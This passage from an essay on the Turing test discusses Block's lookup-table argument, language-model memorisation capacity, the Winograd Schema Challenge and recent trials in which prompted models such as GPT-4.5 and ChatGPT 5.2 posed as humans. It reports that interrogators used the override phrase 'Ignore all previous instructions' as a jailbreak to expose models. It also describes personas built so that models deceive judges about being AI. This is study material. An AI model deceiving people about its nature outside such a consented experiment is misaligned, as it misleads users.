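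McDermott is less sure that the table is stupid. He thinks people ask whether someone looking up the replies would understand the conversation, when they should be considering the table as a whole. He also objects to having people write the table. If an actor played Aunt Bertha live over the teletype, that would obviously be cheating. Now suppose that a vast crowd of actors stays one step ahead of the judge by preparing a reply to every possible next remark. They could then stay two steps ahead, then three, until they had recorded the whole table before the test began. McDermott sees no stage at which the judge stops talking to actors, so he rules out any table written this way.

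McDermott then proposes another way to make the lookup table. Suppose scientists had a program that accurately modelled Aunt Bertha's mind, leaving aside conscious experience. In an hour, the program could receive only finitely many different messages. A compiler, a program that translates and speeds up other programs, could gradually replace the model's general procedures with instructions of the form "if the judge types this, reply with that". The result would be a lookup table that no person had written. McDermott asks at which step the program would have stopped being intelligent, if it was intelligent to begin with. He finds no plausible answer and concludes that we cannot dismiss the possibility that the table is intelligent.

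McDermott shows that the table's cleverness need not come from a team of programmers, but his argument that the table itself might be intelligent is less convincing. Every step preserves the program's replies, but Block claims that two machines can give the same replies and differ in intelligence. A calculator could print a book of every sum of two three-digit numbers, and the book would give the same answers, but it would not add. Similarly, the compiler would have to work out what the model would say in every possible conversation. If anything did Aunt Bertha's thinking, it did so during that work, and the finished table only retrieves the results. The change can be decisive even if no single step seems to be, just as taking away one grain at a time eventually removes a heap of sand.

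The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also stops short of calling Block's machine wholly unintelligent. It discusses a version called Blockhead, which looks like a person and takes all its behaviour from a table, and suggests that an inefficient information processor might still have some intelligence. This is possible if "intelligence" covers any useful information processing, but then a thermostat might have some too, and passing the test would show very little.

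*Behaviorism and psychologism* defends behaviourism. It agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. Even if that is right, it does not help the interrogator, who receives only sensible replies.

### A straw man?

Łupkowski thinks all these arguments attack a test Turing never proposed, since Turing did not want to define thinking. Łupkowski compares this with the psychologist Donald Hebb's distinction between a person's inborn potential, the ability the person actually shows, and the score on a particular test. In Łupkowski's view, Turing was interested only in something like the score, while Turing's critics treat the game as a definition of the ability.

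He is right that Turing gave no definition, but Turing did treat success in the game as a sign of thinking, not just as a score. Block's argument is therefore relevant to anyone who claims that nothing could pass without thinking, whether or not Turing would have made that claim.

Łupkowski also argues that a complete system of answers is impossible even in theory. With the logician Andrzej Wiśniewski, he studied a formal version of the game in which the interrogator can ask as many questions as he likes and set conditions for a correct answer. In a rich enough language, some questions have infinitely many possible answers that no mechanical procedure can list. An interrogator who keeps asking will eventually reach a question that defeats the machine. This does not affect Block's machine, which only has to give sensible answers for an hour, whether or not they are correct. As Aunt Bubbles,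 for example, it can refer a question about relativity to her nephew. Łupkowski and Wiśniewski acknowledge that their result would also defeat a machine that really did think.

Łupkowski puts John Searle's Chinese room (1980) in the same group, but it is a different argument. Searle, a philosopher, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English. By following the rules, he matches symbols by their shapes and produces answers that a native speaker might have written, although he understands no Chinese. The rule book could be a table of stored replies or any other program, including one that reasons and learns, because Searle concludes that no program can produce understanding merely by manipulating symbols. Calculations about the size of a table therefore do not answer his argument. Block claims only that one very simple kind of symbol manipulation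 is unintelligent, and he thinks that some other kinds would be intelligent.

### Refuting a definition and refuting a test

Block replies to complaints about size that his machine only has to be possible in principle. If intelligence simply is the ability to pass the test, then an unintelligent machine that passes would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor, and could not exist even under different laws of physics. One coherent description of such a machine is enough to refute the definition, and nobody has shown that Block's description is incoherent.

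A practical test does not have to meet this standard. A pregnancy test is useful if it rarely gives a false positive, even if one can imagine a chemical that would fool it every time. McDermott quotes Copeland and Proudfoot, who similarly argue that Turing needed to claim only that a machine that does well in the game thinks if it exists in the actual world, not that this is true in every possible world. No complete table could exist in the actual world, so Block's machine is no reason to distrust the result when a machine passes a long test with searching questions.

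Other unintelligent machines might still pass the test. Shieber says he has answered only Block's argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that ruling out a giant table does not rule out every other way to simulate intelligence. Block suggested combining a relatively small number of stored trees with a bag of tricks like ELIZA's. McDermott objects that nobody has found a short list of tricks that would work, and that cutting the table down to a practical size requires solving the hard problems of language and reasoning. His objection was strong when programmers had to write every trick by hand, but it is less clear how it applies to a language model, which acquires its methods by training on human writing and can answer questions that nobody wrote a reply to.

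## Passing by learning from large text corpora

A language model learns from a text corpus that contains an enormous number of human exchanges, including ones in which somebody asks a stranger where he grew up or why a joke was funny. The model does not store a reply to every possible conversation, but it will often sound human if it carries on a chat the way people usually do. The interrogator sees only a sensible reply and cannot tell whether the model worked it out or produced something close to a passage in its corpus.

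Block's machine only had to be possible in principle, but this criticism applies to programs that people use every day. The interrogator also cannot check the corpus. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in *How much do language models memorize?* Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need more than 80,000 years to read them all. Morris and colleagues predict that most modern models have trained on too much text for anyone to tell reliably, by examining the finished model, whether an average passage was in its corpus.

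Rapaport's *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) distinguishes three views: language models have passed the test and therefore think, they have passed but are not intelligent, and no model has passed. The concern that models pass by learning from large text corpora is an argument for the second view.

### Philosophical questions as a remedy

The philosopher Arthur Schwaninger argues in *The Philosophising Machine* (2022) that a language model might pass the test by rearranging words and sentences from its training text, and that an interrogator without a precise idea of what that text contained would not notice. To separate systems that can only use language from those that understand it, he proposes asking philosophical questions that require no prior knowledge but that nobody can answer properly without self-reflection.

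One such question might be "Could you be wrong about whether you are in pain?" No one can settle it by consulting a reference book, but a person who has never read philosophy can still think about it. By contrast, a machine could answer "What is the capital of France?" by retrieving a single word.

Philosophers' books and articles discuss mistakes about pain at length, as do students' essays and arguments on internet forums. The corpus can therefore contain thousands of answers even to a question that a person could answer without prior knowledge.

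*Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) describes an experiment with GPT-3, an early language model, which was given further training on the works of Daniel Dennett. The experimenters put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and then to the model, and collected four of the model's answers to each question without picking the best ones. Experts on Dennett's work identified his answers more often than chance, but much less often than the experimenters had expected. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and ordinary participants performed close to chance.

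Schwaninger could reply that these judges had to decide who wrote an answer, not whether its author understood it. They also could not ask follow-up questions. But his interrogator would have to recognise self-reflection from written answers, and most people could not tell GPT-3's answers from those of a man who had reflected on such matters for fifty years. Unless GPT-3 was capable of self-reflection, which few people believe, answers that seem to show self-reflection are poor evidence of it.

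An interrogator could improve the test by inventing a case that no philosopher has discussed. The test would then depend on the novelty of the case, and the question might no longer need to be philosophical. The test might also fail people, since many adults would have no real answer to a question about the limits of self-knowledge.

### Questions about unconscious associations

Long before language models, the psychologist Robert French thought he had found questions that no machine could answer from text. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), he accepted that anything that passed the test would be intelligent, but argued that passing required having experienced the world as people do.

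French compared the Turing test to a "Seagull Test" for flight, devised by islanders who have seen no flying animals except seagulls. A machine passes if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Jet aeroplanes and helicopters fail, although they fly. He thought the Turing test likewise detects only human intelligence.

French's questions probe what he called the *subcognitive* level, the network of unconscious associations that people build up over their lives. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread". An interrogator could measure such differences in a group of people the day before the test, give both hidden players the same task, and identify the human as the player whose times were closer to the group's average.

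French expected critics to call this unfair, so he also devised questions that look like ordinary conversation. The interrogator asks the players to rate, from 0 to 10, "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. "Flugblogs" brings to mind "ugh", "thug" and "blob", so it is a terrible name for a cereal. "Flugly" contains "ugly", but it also suggests "snugly" and "cuddly", so it suits a bear. Nobody could prepare answers for every word an interrogator might invent. Other questions combine familiar words in odd ways, such as by asking the players to rate dry leaves as hiding places or purses as weapons.

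French did not think the rules could exclude such questions, because the associations they test also guide ordinary thinking. He imagined a being exactly like us except that its eyes were on its knees. Nobody supposes that intelligence depends on where the eyes are, but this being would experience long trousers, bicycles and crowded corridors differently, and enough questions would reveal the difference. If he is right, typed communication does not separate mind from body as completely as Turing hoped.

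French's method of choosing the human has a weakness. Suppose three people rate "Flugly" as a name for a bear at 5, 7 and 9, an average of 7. A machine that answers 7 is closer to the average than two of the three people. Because individuals have quirks, a system that had learned what people say on average might beat most of them. French assumed that a machine could learn those averages only by living a human life. He considered programming the associations in by hand, which he rightly thought hopeless, but he didn't consider that a machine might learn them from what people write.

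### From word counts to recorded lives

*Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (Turney, 2001) tried to answer such questions with a search engine covering about 350 million web pages. The method relies on the idea that words with related meanings tend to occur near each other. To rate "Flugly" as a name for a teddy bear, Turney took the pages containing "teddy" and "bear" and calculated the proportion that had a word beginning with "Flu" within ten words of "bear". He rated it as a name for an actress and for an accountant in the same way, using "glamorous" and "actress" for the first and "movie" and "accountant" for the second. A fixed rule then turned the lowest proportion into a rating of 1 and the highest into a 10.

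| "Flugly" as a name for | Pages with a "Flu" word nearby | Pages searched | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| a glamorous Hollywood actress | 1 | 12,216 | 1 |
| an accountant in a W. C. Fields film | 4 | 21,682 | 2 |
| a child's teddy bear | 421 | 508,833 | 10 |

French had given the same ranking, although he thought the name was good for the accountant. Turney had allowed himself only one attempt at each question, so he could not adjust the method until the answers looked right.

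The result is still fragile. Two more pages with a suitable word near "actress" would have put the actress ahead of the accountant. The rule also has to give one of the three names a 10, even if all of them are dreadful. Turney assumed that the machine could already handle conscious reasoning, so he chose the search words himself. French and Labiouse replied in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* that the method fails even on simple questions of this type.

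Counting neighbouring words was certainly too crude, but Turney had found a gap in French's argument that did not depend on the search engine. People who have hugged teddy bears write about them, and their writing reflects the associations they have formed. With enough text and a better method, a machine that had never touched a teddy bear might learn many of those associations.

By 2012 French largely agreed. His article in *Science* that year, *Dusting Off the Turing Test*, opens with an experiment in which readers put their palms together with the two middle fingers folded down so that their knuckles touch, then try to part each of the other pairs of fingertips. The ring fingers hardly move. In 1990 he would have expected a question about this to expose a machine without hands. But he now wrote that somebody had almost certainly done the experiment and might well have described it online,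 or would do so after reading his article.

French went further and imagined a record of everything a person had ever seen, heard, said and read, with similar records for millions of other people. The idea had some basis, since researchers had already filmed and recorded about 85 per cent of one child's waking life up to the age of three. He suggested that a machine might use such data to build a network of associations similar enough to a person's to pass the test. Language models have learned from far less than French imagined, mostly text and no complete record of anyone's life.

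French pointed out that nobody denies that a chess computer plays chess, however it does so, and asked whether simulated intelligence is fundamentally different. He did not conclude that a machine that passed the test by learning from text would be a fraud. In another 2012 article, *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, he recommended giving up on building machines that imitate people perfectly and instead treating computers as sophisticated sources of information that people can talk to.

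### The Winograd schemas

While French was changing his mind, the computer scientist Hector Levesque was looking for questions that a large corpus would not help to answer. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, proposed pairs of sentences such as these:

- A trophy will not go into a brown suitcase because it is too big. Which of the two is too big?
- A trophy will not go into a brown suitcase because it is too small. Which of the two is too small?

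The answer is the trophy in the first case and the suitcase in the second. Only one word differs, and the reader has to know something about fitting things into containers to see why that changes the answer. Levesque named the pairs after Terry Winograd, who published an example in 1972 in which councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence or, in the other version, because "they" advocated it.

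Each question has two possible answers, so guessing gets half of them right on average, while people score about 95 per cent. The answers can be marked without a judge, and a program cannot avoid a question by changing the subject or making a joke, as the Loebner Prize programs did. The program also does not have to pretend to be anyone.

The paired sentences were meant to keep programs from passing by statistics alone. A program that always chose the noun nearer the pronoun would get one sentence of every pair wrong. Levesque and colleagues also tried to exclude pairs in which one word gave the answer away. They rejected a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic", since pills cannot be pregnant and a program could learn this from any large corpus. In another sentence, they replaced a racing car with a delivery van because "racing car" and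 "fast" so often occur together. They thought these precautions would make the test "Google-proof", provided nobody had posted the answers on the web.

For some years the Winograd Schema Challenge seemed to work. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that six programs entered the only contest, in 2016, and the best scored 58 per cent on 60 similar pronoun problems. In May 2019 a language model reached 72.5 per cent on a standard set of 273 schema sentences, and by November the best result was 90.1 per cent.

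A language model can attempt such a question by replacing the pronoun with each noun in turn and comparing the probabilities it assigns to the resulting sentences. When the sentence ends in "too small", a good model assigns a higher probability to "because the suitcase is too small". Levesque and colleagues were right that counting how often "suitcase" occurs near "small" would not be enough to answer the question, but they did not foresee a system that learned from text how the likely meaning of one word depends on all the others in the sentence. Developers trained the successful models on very large corpora, and often trained them further on problems of the same type.

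Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom helped design the challenge, admit that the success proved less than the designers had hoped. Simple word associations were enough to settle 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree falls through the roof of a house and somebody has to get "it" repaired, and people talk about repairing roofs much more often than repairing trees. Other researchers found that the models' scores dropped significantly when they tightened the scoring, removed such clues and changed the training. The models may also have picked up some of the required knowledge from copies of the schemas in the corpus, since Davis had put them on the web and hundreds of articles have quoted the one about the trophy.

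The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted much of this in an email to Davis in February 2011. He expected engineers to find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for this one kind of sentence without making progress on understanding. Kocijan and colleagues conclude that he was right, and that solving the schemas does not show a general capacity for common sense. Their conclusion concerns the models of that time, but solving the schemas still does not show that capacity.

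*WinoWhat* (2025) complicates the idea that a model must either remember an answer or understand the question. The experimenters took sentences from WinoGrande, a much larger collection modelled on the schemas, and reworded them without changing their meaning. Every model they tested did worse on the new versions. Yet they found very little sign that the models had memorised the originals. The models may have relied on clues in the original wording, which is neither repeating a stored answer nor thinking about trophies and suitcases. (The drop would mean less if people also found the new sentences harder.)

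### Why a language model is not a lookup table

Both a lookup-table machine and a language model take the conversation so far and produce a reply. The table contains a separate entry for each conversation and gives no reply if the entry is missing. A language model instead contains *parameters*, a fixed set of numbers adjusted during training. It turns the conversation into numbers, combines them with the parameters in a long series of calculations, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

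A language model uses the same parameters in every conversation. Each training passage changes them slightly, so what the model learns from a cookery forum can affect its answer about chemistry. It can also respond to a sentence that nobody has written before. McDermott's table needed a separate branch for every name a judge might give, but a language model receives the earlier messages as input and can usually repeat whatever name appears there.

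One could still list a given model's replies to every input of a given length in a table, but this would not make the model a table, just as printing a book of sums does not make a calculator a book. Block's conclusion about the table therefore does not automatically apply to a machine that produces its replies by another method.

The amount a model can remember also rules out a complete table. Morris and colleagues measured this by asking how much a trained model helps to compress a text. A text to which a model gives the probability *p* can be squeezed into about −log₂ *p* bits, so a less surprising text takes fewer bits. They compared the trained model with a reference model that captures only the general patterns in such texts. The number of bits memorised from a text *x* is

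*M*(*x*) = log₂ max(*p*(trained), *p*(reference)) − log₂ *p*(reference).

If the reference model needs 1,000 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 400, the trained model has memorised 600 bits of it. The comparison with the reference model keeps ordinary knowledge of the language from counting as memory of the passage.

To find how much a language model can memorise, researchers trained models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so any success had to come from memory. As they increased the amount of data, the total memorised rose and then levelled off. They repeated this with models of different sizes and found a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with twice as many binary digits raised the average memorised per parameter only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

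If the same figure holds for a model with a trillion parameters, far larger than any they tested, the model could memorise 3.6 trillion bits. At Shannon's rate of about one bit per character, that is enough for 3.6 billion conversations of 1,000 characters each. There are about 10³⁰¹ plausible conversations of that length, so the model could hold fewer than one in 10²⁹¹ of them. Even if it used Block's more compact tree and only one bit for each reply, it would run out of room after the interrogator had typed 41 characters, or about eight words.

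*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for a different set of models, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 4 bits from earlier measurements. The exact figure hardly matters, because even a capacity a hundred times higher than 3.6 bits per parameter would let the tree cover only about seven more characters.

A model also cannot store most of its corpus. The model trained on 15 trillion tokens had 8 billion parameters, so it could memorise some 29 billion bits. If a token has about four characters, the corpus contained around 60 trillion bits, or 2,000 times as much. In experiments on real text, Morris and colleagues found that models memorise individual passages until they reach capacity, then increasingly replace those details with general patterns that work across many texts.

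These calculations do not refute the practical criticism. Most first exchanges between strangers come from a small, repetitive part of the possible conversations, so room for 3.6 billion of them would cover a lot of small talk. A model also does not need an exact match, since it can adapt a common answer to a slightly different question.

### What models repeat word for word

Language models sometimes reproduce their training text exactly. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word for ever. It eventually stopped and printed other text, some of which matched existing web pages word for word. A model can therefore memorise long passages, though not the whole corpus, and a user who does not recognise a passage could easily take it for the model's own work.

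Morris and colleagues argue that not every such match proves memory. With a suitable prompt, people can get a language model to produce almost any string. The model can also produce a match by working out the answer. Suppose a corpus contains the question "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" and its 31-digit answer. If the model later gives those digits, it may have remembered them or done the multiplication, and the output is the same either way.

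Conversely, a reply that matches nothing in the corpus may still be a lightly altered copy, or the model may have used a clue like the ones in the Winograd sentences. So even if an interrogator could compare replies with the corpus, the comparison would not always show how the model had produced them.

When a machine passes, the transcript does not show whether it remembered its answers, followed shallow clues or reasoned. This is a good objection to treating a pass as conclusive, but it gives no reason to believe that the machine only repeated remembered answers, just as a teacher who cannot tell whether a pupil copied an essay has not shown that he did.

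### An answer that no corpus contained

Giving AI a problem that nobody has solved is a better test of whether it can do more than repeat its training data. One such problem concerned multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The schoolbook method for two four-by-four matrices takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen published a shortcut that reduces this to 49 and also works as a building block for larger matrices.

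In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaEvolve had found a method of the same kind that needs 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a computer program. Another program runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes.

A system that only returned what people had written would have given Strassen's method, which uses 49 multiplications. Anyone can check the new method by working through the algebra, so it had to be correct, not just sound convincing.

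The language models may well have only recombined ideas from their corpus, while the scoring program picked out the combinations that worked. But mathematicians also recombine old ideas and discard the attempts that fail, so this is not enough to show that a system lacks intelligence.

AlphaEvolve's method refutes the general claim that a system built on human writing can only repeat what people have already written. It does not show that every language model reasons, or that any model reasons whenever it chats. A model that helps to find new mathematics may still answer "How was your weekend?" with the most ordinary reply, and in a chat no scoring program filters out its failures.

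### Turing's oral examination today

Turing's way of exposing what somebody had learnt "parrot fashion" was the viva voce, or oral examination. In his example, after the candidate rejects "a winter's day" for the first line of the sonnet, the examiner asks whether Mr Pickwick, the cheerful old gentleman in Dickens's novel, reminds the candidate of Christmas. The candidate says he does, in a way, and the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison. The candidate replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

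The examiner changes one thing at a time and checks that the answer changes for the right reason, much as Levesque later did by swapping "big" and "small". Each question also depends on the previous answer, so the candidate cannot prepare the whole exchange.

Turing's actual questions would be useless now, because people have quoted them since 1950 and they probably appear many times in a language model's training data. The same thing happened to the trophy and suitcase example, and French expected it to happen to his finger experiment. An interrogator who wants to rule out memory has to supply new material and then keep changing it.

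The interrogator might say that he tried to push a cello through a letterbox but it was too narrow, and ask what was too narrow. That question alone is a weak test because the sentence resembles the one about the trophy. He could then ask whether it would have helped to take the strings off or to burn the cello first, and what he should tell the orchestra. Or he could write four bad lines of verse on the spot, ask which word to change, and object to the suggestion. French's test with invented names would also work if the interrogator made up new names and asked for reasons as well as ratings. To avoid familiar subjects, he could open a book at random and base his next question on the first noun he saw.

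The strongest language models of late 2026 would probably answer most of these questions well. The interrogator would then have good evidence that the machine was not reciting, but he might be no closer to knowing which player was human. Turing's examiner did not have this problem, because he only wanted to know whether the candidate understood the sonnet.

Such questioning also takes time. Turing's eight lines about the sonnet come to about a hundred words, which take two and a half minutes to type at 40 words a minute. A five-minute game has room for two exchanges of that length.

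## What recent trials with language models measured

The best-known trial of language models, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), used five-minute games, and few interrogators asked anything as searching as Turing's questions about the sonnet. They took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of its games, but in only 36 per cent when it had plainer instructions, so this rate cannot be a simple measure of a model's intelligence.

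### The games in San Diego

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had first tried the two-player version. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 54 per cent of five-minute conversations. That figure is hard to interpret, because an interrogator who meets one player at a time may be inclined to answer "human" either way. In the three-player version, the interrogator knows that exactly one of the two players is human, so this inclination makes no difference.

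The participants in the new trial were 126 psychology undergraduates, who received course credit, and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the hidden human. Interrogators saw both chats side by side and sent the first message in each. After at most five minutes, they chose the player they thought was human and gave their reasons. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. A typical chat had eight messages, so interrogators usually judged each player on about four replies.

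Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses before running the studies, which made it harder to pick a favourable test afterwards. A model would pass if its win rate was not significantly below 50 per cent. This rule is too lenient by itself, since any machine would pass if the interrogators guessed at random. Jones and Bergen therefore included a program that attentive interrogators ought to catch.

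ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s, looks for keywords in a message and applies a fixed rule to the words around them. If someone types "I am worried about my exam", a rule for "I am" can keep the rest of the sentence, swap "my" for "your", and produce "How long have you been worried about your exam?" The program does this without any representation of what an exam is or why anyone would worry about one. If it finds no keyword, it uses a stock phrase such as "Please go on."

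Jones and Bergen tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, with two sets of instructions. In the basic prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it some background information. In the persona prompt, they also described a character for it to play. They gave an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, only the basic prompt.

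| Player | Instructions | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, Prolific | Win rate, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators correctly identified ELIZA as the machine about three times in four, so they were not simply guessing. In both groups, they picked GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt over the real humans far more often than chance would explain. The Prolific group also picked LLaMa-3.1 over the real humans more often than not, but the undergraduates picked each about equally often.

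The lenient rule matters more for the basic prompt. With that prompt, GPT-4.5 won 42 per cent of its 76 games in the Prolific group. This is not significantly below 50 per cent, so it passed by the rule, although its true win rate could plausibly have been as low as 32 per cent. Jones and Bergen do not count this as a robust pass, since both models clearly failed with the undergraduates. When experimenters treat "no significant difference" as success, a machine can pass more easily in a small trial than in a large one.

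Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 per cent of the time, so they would have been right 73 per cent of the time if they had reversed all their verdicts. They must therefore have noticed some difference between the players and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen reply that one real person might also regularly seem more human than another. This is a reasonable defence of calling the result a pass, but it means that the players were not strictly indistinguishable.

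### What the persona prompt changed

The character in the persona prompt was an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen it after trying five prompts and seven models in an earlier exploratory study. They then tested the best combinations on new participants, so chance results in the exploratory study cannot explain the outcome. But the model that achieved 73 per cent had instructions that the experimenters had already found to work well.

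Changing the prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, from 36 to 73 per cent, and raised LLaMa-3.1's from 38 to 56 per cent, although each model's knowledge was the same under both prompts. With the basic prompt, GPT-4.5 was not reliably ahead of ELIZA in either group of participants, even though it can summarise a novel or write a computer program and ELIZA cannot. With the two groups combined, its 13-point lead is probably real but small for such a difference in ability. The win rate therefore depends at least as much on how a model presents itself as on what it can do.

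How well a model does still depends on its ability, which good instructions can reveal but not supply. ELIZA could not have followed a persona prompt, and LLaMa-3.1 did worse than GPT-4.5 with the same one. To play the character, a model has to understand an unexpected question and invent an answer that suits an introverted nineteen-year-old.

Jones and Bergen argue that a model's need for a prompt does not undermine its pass. Somebody has to program or instruct any AI system, and Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA's rules by hand. A language model with no instructions would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train the prompted behavior into a model, and this would hardly change what the result meant. In the 2025 preprint, they added that adapting so easily to a prompt is itself a form of flexibility.

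They are right that following such instructions well is a skill, as it is for an actor who improvises from a director's short character sketch. But working out which character will convince people is a separate skill, and in San Diego the experimenters mostly worked that out themselves. Sterrett valued the man-woman game because the player had to notice for himself which of his habits would give him away. GPT-4.5 had that chance with the basic prompt, which stated the goal but not the method, and it did poorly. Bergen draws the same distinction in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, saying that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able "to figure out what it would take".

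Jones and Bergen argue that tricks such as slang and lower-case letters could not succeed alone, because to pass, a model must seem more human than half the real people it meets. This argument would be more persuasive if the real people had also been coached. They were trying to convince the interrogator, but nobody had given them a character that had already worked in an exploratory study. Jones and Bergen suggest that the humans might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted nineteen-year-old who used slang, but the trials did not test this.

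By human-likeness, the quality they say the test measures, Jones and Bergen mean how well a player fits the interrogator's idea of a human or departs from their idea of a machine. That would explain how a machine can seem more human than people do. It also fits some of ELIZA's wins, which came from interrogators who thought no AI would be so rude or sarcastic. They expected an AI to be a polite assistant, which nobody could have expected in 1966. If Jones and Bergen are right, the same program could do better or worse from one decade to the next.

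### What the interrogators asked

Interrogators made small talk about such things as the player's day or job in 61 per cent of the games. They asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half, asked outright whether the player was human in 19 per cent, and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12 per cent. One game could involve several of these. The chess problems and sums that Turing used as examples belong to the knowledge and reasoning group.

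Questions about the weather and about human experiences were among the least effective ways to identify a language model. Jones and Bergen suggest that this is because models are trained on so much text about experiences such as falling in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Interrogators were best at telling models from people when they said something strange, such as a string of random letters, or tried a *jailbreak*, a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions, such as "Ignore all previous instructions". Few interrogators used these methods, and those who did may have been more skilful in general, so it is uncertain whether the methods would work as well for everyone.

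When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned a player's style of writing (27 per cent of games) or the flow of the conversation (23 per cent). Many cited only a feeling. The most accurate verdicts were based on how a player handled questions, such as always asking one back, or on something the player did not know. One interrogator chose correctly because the player did not know something "that any AI should know".

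Turing foresaw a little of this, since he expected a machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic to hide one inhuman talent. A language model now has to hide its knowledge of most subjects. Few people can discuss medieval law, organic chemistry and Portuguese grammar in the same five minutes, so an interrogator has some reason to decide that a player who can is the machine.

The undergraduates were better interrogators than the Prolific participants. They asked more questions about logic and mathematics, but they also did better with nearly every other kind of question. Jones and Bergen think the students may have benefited from going to the same university as the human player, which gave them common ground such as knowing where to get lunch. The students still chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student in more than two-thirds of its games.

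### A model that wrote its own persona

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a model to do worse in Finnish. Models have far less Finnish than English to learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. In an earlier Finnish experiment, even second-generation Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as members of the majority.

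Thirty-six people completed the experiment in May 2026, with ChatGPT 5.2 as the machine. Each person was both an interrogator and a hidden human, questioning one participant while answering another. Of the 36 final judgements, 17 were correct (47 per cent), 16 were wrong, and three were too unsure to count as either. Interrogators did not beat chance, although Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that they would.

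This pass also rests on a failure to find a difference, and the trial was much smaller than Jones and Bergen's. Among the interrogators who were not just guessing, the true rate of correct judgements could plausibly be from 35 to 67 per cent. Interrogators also gave verdicts after each question, and these make the result somewhat firmer. Of the 178 verdicts, 66 were right and 70 were wrong.

Segersven and Henttonen asked the model itself to write the persona. They described the experiment and asked it to suggest a prompt that would make a language model a credible imitator. The resulting prompt described a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35 who aimed "not to appear intelligent or helpful" but to seem ordinary. The character could forget details, dodge questions and write incomplete sentences, and was to avoid lists and balanced arguments.

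That is close to the advice Jones and Bergen had to give GPT-4.5, so Bergen's doubt about whether models can work out how to seem human may already be out of date. But ChatGPT 5.2 was a newer model and could plan before the conversation began, and nobody has reported how GPT-4.5 does when it first writes its own persona. The experimenters also told ChatGPT 5.2 how long the other player's answer was so that it could match the length, which was help no human player had. This removed a possible clue that had little to do with Finnish culture, but it may also have made the imitation easier.

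Colloquial Finnish misled interrogators more than any other feature, although Segersven and Henttonen had expected it to defeat the machine. Sixteen interrogators treated it as a sign of a human author in a total of 23 judgements, of which two were right, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. In one exchange, the interrogator asked what advice the players would give their ten-year-old selves. One player wrote loosely about not worrying what others think, and the other recommended taking up exercise and buying Bitcoin at eighteen. The interrogator ignored the advice itself and chose the first player as the human because of a missing comma and a slangy verb.

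In earlier imitation games between people, a player's language was the best way to catch an impostor, since outsiders rarely master a group's way of talking. Judging by language works against an interrogator when a machine has learned to write colloquially. Interrogators who relied on a player's memories, tastes or feelings were right slightly more often than wrong, but they were less confident in their final verdicts. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the San Diego result, where questions about human experience worked badly, because Segersven and Henttonen classified the grounds for each verdict rather than the question. An interrogator can ask about a childhood memory and then judge the answer by its punctuation.

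### Single answers and recorded speech

The largest collection of results is in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, for which Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues ran 72,191 "Turing-like" tests with 1,916 human judges. The tests covered six tasks, including describing a picture, giving the first word that a cue word brings to mind, naming the main colour in an image, and conversation. In most of them, the judge saw one finished answer or conversation and said whether it came from a human or a machine. The judge in these tests could not ask questions or compare two contestants.

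Zhang and colleagues measured how well judges told humans and machines apart by averaging the share of human answers that judges called human and the share of machine answers that they called machine. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect judgement gives 1. The result was 0.57 for both conversations and picture captions, and 0.53 for word associations. In conversations, judges recognised 66 per cent of the human contributions but only 47 per cent of the machine contributions.

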